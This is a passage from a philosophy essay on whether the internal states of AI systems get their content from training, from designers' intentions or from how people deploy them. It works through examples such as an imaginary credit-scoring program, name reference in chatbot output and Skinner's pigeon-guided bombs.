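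The example counts against Hurshman's first step, but it may not show that intention gives the minerals their function. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because harbours made with it lasted. If so, the minerals were there partly because of what earlier minerals had done, and they have the same function on a theory based on copying. The first batch mixed would be a better test. Its maker wanted it to survive in the sea, and it did, because of minerals that got into it by luck. It is much less clear that these minerals had the function of forming plates.

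Williams sets out three things that a theory of functions for AI systems should do:

1. *It should set a standard.* On a causal-role account, a part that stops making its contribution simply has a different effect. On Williams's account it is malfunctioning, because people's purposes determine what the whole system is supposed to do.
2. *It should allow misrepresentation.* A component that is supposed to carry information about some condition, and fails to, has misrepresented it.
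3. *It should be relevant to explanation.* The functions should be the ones that researchers need when they explain how AI systems work.

He thinks that functions from training also meet the first two requirements, but that only deployment functions meet the third.

The account requires success as well as intention, so people can't create content just by wanting it. If a gambler uses a chatbot to predict lottery numbers, the chatbot has the deployment function of predicting them, but none of its components helps it do so, and so none has the function of carrying information about the lottery. Unlike theories based on training, the account also implies that if an untrained model happened to have the same weights as a trained one, its states would have content as soon as people used it to answer questions.

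### What interpretability researchers need

Williams's third requirement concerns *interpretability*, the study of how AI systems work internally. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe one branch as the attempt to explain networks by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Interpretability researchers want to predict when a model will fail, correct its faults and build better models. Williams argues that these aims have little to do with history, and that researchers credit a component with content to explain how it helps with the tasks people now use the model for.

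In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers notes that a common way to find out what a unit represents is to alter its activity and see what else changes, especially the system's outputs. Researchers tested Othello-GPT this way. The method shows what a state does now, but not why training produced it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends taking a network apart to see how each component serves the purposes of the whole.

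But methods don't settle what content is, as the comparison with water suggested. The field also probably lacks a settled notion of error. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, one speaker complains that most interpretability work doesn't deal with misrepresentation at all. If that is right, current practice gives little evidence about which standard of error researchers need.

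The agent that ran past the coin raises a further difficulty. Suppose people use it to collect coins, and one of its states tracks the end wall. When somebody moves the coin, a researcher who knows that the state tracks the wall can predict that the agent will ignore the coin. But on Williams's account, tracking the wall is not the state's deployment function, because it no longer contributes to what people use the agent for. Theories based on what explained past success do no better, since they favour the coin as the state's content. Knowing what information the agent uses is the most useful for predicting this failure, regardless of what its designers wanted or what training rewarded.

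### One program and three standards

A research programme at Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI, *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, lists among its open questions how a system's task relates to its training objective, and what role the intentions of designers and users play. SmartCredit, an imaginary program in the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, shows why the answers matter. Training rewards the program for matching past ratings by human assessors, but its makers want it to show whether people are creditworthy. In the book, a bank uses it to refuse a mortgage. To separate users' intentions from designers', suppose that a letting agency buys the program to predict which tenants will pay their rent late.

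S is the state that produces the verdict "high risk". Tom is self-employed and would repay any loan, but his income is irregular, so he would often be late with the rent. The old assessors distrusted irregular incomes and would have rated him high risk. S becomes active in his case. Maria has a steady salary and a good record with loans, so the assessors would have trusted her, but she is careless about paying rent. S stays inactive in her case.

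| What S is supposed to track | Source of the standard | Tom (S active) | Maria (S inactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the assessors would have rated the person high risk | Training objective | Correct | Correct |
| Whether the person would fail to repay a loan | Designers' wish | Error | Correct |
| Whether the person will pay rent late | Agency's use | Correct | Error |

The last row requires S to be of some use to the agency. Suppose that 10 per cent of all tenants pay late, but that 30 per cent of those who activate S do:

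P(late | S active) = 0.3 > P(late) = 0.1

S then helps the agency avoid late payers, and its deployment function is to carry information about late rent, even though seven in ten of its warnings are false.

Defenders of training-based content could dispute the first row by saying that S survived training because it tracked creditworthiness, and that the ratings were only an intermediate step, like the father's approval in the lessons about robins. S would then be wrong about Tom. But this reply works only to the extent that the ratings were accurate. If the assessors distrusted self-employed people whether or not they repaid, that prejudice, rather than creditworthiness, explains part of what S does.

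Williams's account has a different problem with the same case. His first definition covers designing, deploying and using, so the designers' wish and the agency's use each give the program a function, and S is both mistaken and correct about Tom. If only the current use counts, S's content changes on the day the agency buys the program, as Q's did in Panama. And if the bank and the agency use the same copy at the same time, S presumably represents one thing for the bank and another for the agency. This may be harmless for someone who wants to know whether the program is good enough for a particular job, but it is harder to accept as an account of what the program itself represents.

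### Reference through design

Designers' intentions may better explain what a model's words refer to. Steffen Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, has argued that the names in a language model's output refer because the model belongs to a chain of communication. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this on the grounds that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books doesn't thereby take part in the authors' conversations. The article argues instead that the model's names refer because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded.

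The article compares the model with simpler devices. A thermostat that reads "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but it displays a truth because it is doing what its designers made it to do. In another example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and each gets automatic messages from the bank. "Samuel" refers to the father in some messages and the son in others, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind when a message goes out. So a general intention can be enough to make a particular name refer.

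This helps explain how a new name coined by a model can refer to something, which chains of communication can't explain. The designers never thought about the thing it names, but nobody at the bank thought about Samuel either. The bank's system, however, has a record linking each message to one customer, who once filled in a form. A general wish that a chatbot should speak the truth doesn't by itself determine which Aristotle it is talking about. According to the article, the model in effect picks people out by detailed descriptions drawn from the statistics of its training text. Kripke attacked this kind of theory because a speaker can refer to Einstein while believing only that he invented the atomic bomb.

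The article's case against chains of communication is also weaker than it looks. Counting the word "and" in a text ignores what the text is about, whereas a model trained on text about Einstein learns patterns that exist partly because of Einstein. Some of the article's evidence about how ChatGPT works comes from ChatGPT's own answers, which, as its appendix shows, repeat published accounts and aren't based on any inspection of the system.

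Cappelen and Dever also start from Kripke. They are *externalists*, who hold that content depends on a system's relations to things outside it, and they propose to strip existing externalist theories of whatever applies only to human beings. On this approach, SmartCredit's verdict could be about credit risk because it is causally linked to the people who built the program and to the applicants they rated. It wouldn't matter if the program reached the verdict by a method no assessor would recognise. But the verdict is linked to the assessors' opinions as well as to the applicants' reliability, so externalism alone doesn't determine which of the first two rows of the table is correct.

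### Two contents at once

Training and intention need not compete if they fix the content of different things. During the Second World War, Skinner trained pigeons to steer bombs, though the military never used them. Each bird was rewarded with grain for pecking at an image of the target ship, and its pecks were meant to guide the bomb. The military's purposes could make a peck on the left of the screen a signal that the ship was to the left. But hardly anyone would say that these purposes changed what the pigeon saw or wanted. The pigeon knew nothing about ships, and its own rewards had already given its states a function.

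SmartCredit could be similar. The words "high risk" on the screen have their ordinary English meaning, which is also what the makers intended, so they are false of Tom. But the state S, which produced them, may correctly represent him as someone the assessors would have distrusted, because that is what it learned to track. Separating the two helps anyone repairing the program, because it shows that the program learned the assessors' ratings accurately and that the mistake was choosing those ratings as a guide to credit.

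A defender of deployment functions can reply that a pigeon needs grain, whereas nothing matters to SmartCredit, so only people's purposes can set a standard for it. This reply succeeds only if training cannot set a standard by itself. Coelho Mollo, who with Millière had defended the view that content can come from training, is more doubtful in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). He finds it unclear whether training is the kind of learning that can give states representational functions. Even if it is, he thinks someone must still show that training selects states for tracking the world and not just human representations of it.

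He sees three options: applying existing theories of representation to networks unchanged, which he thinks is unpromising; adjusting them; or developing quite different ones. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* explores the third option, on which the contents of AI systems, and whatever fixes them, might be unlike anything in the human case. Coelho Mollo warns that such a theory might no longer justify using the methods of cognitive science to study networks. Appealing to deployment functions carries some of this risk, because people's brain states don't get their content from anyone deploying them.

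A machine might also supply part of the standard itself. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some artifacts have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep a state tied to the same thing. If a thermostat compared several sensors and ignored one that a match had heated, its own workings would support the view that it represents the temperature of the room rather than that of the strip. SmartCredit, as described, has no such mechanism. Once training ends, it receives no information about whether Tom repaid a loan or paid his rent.
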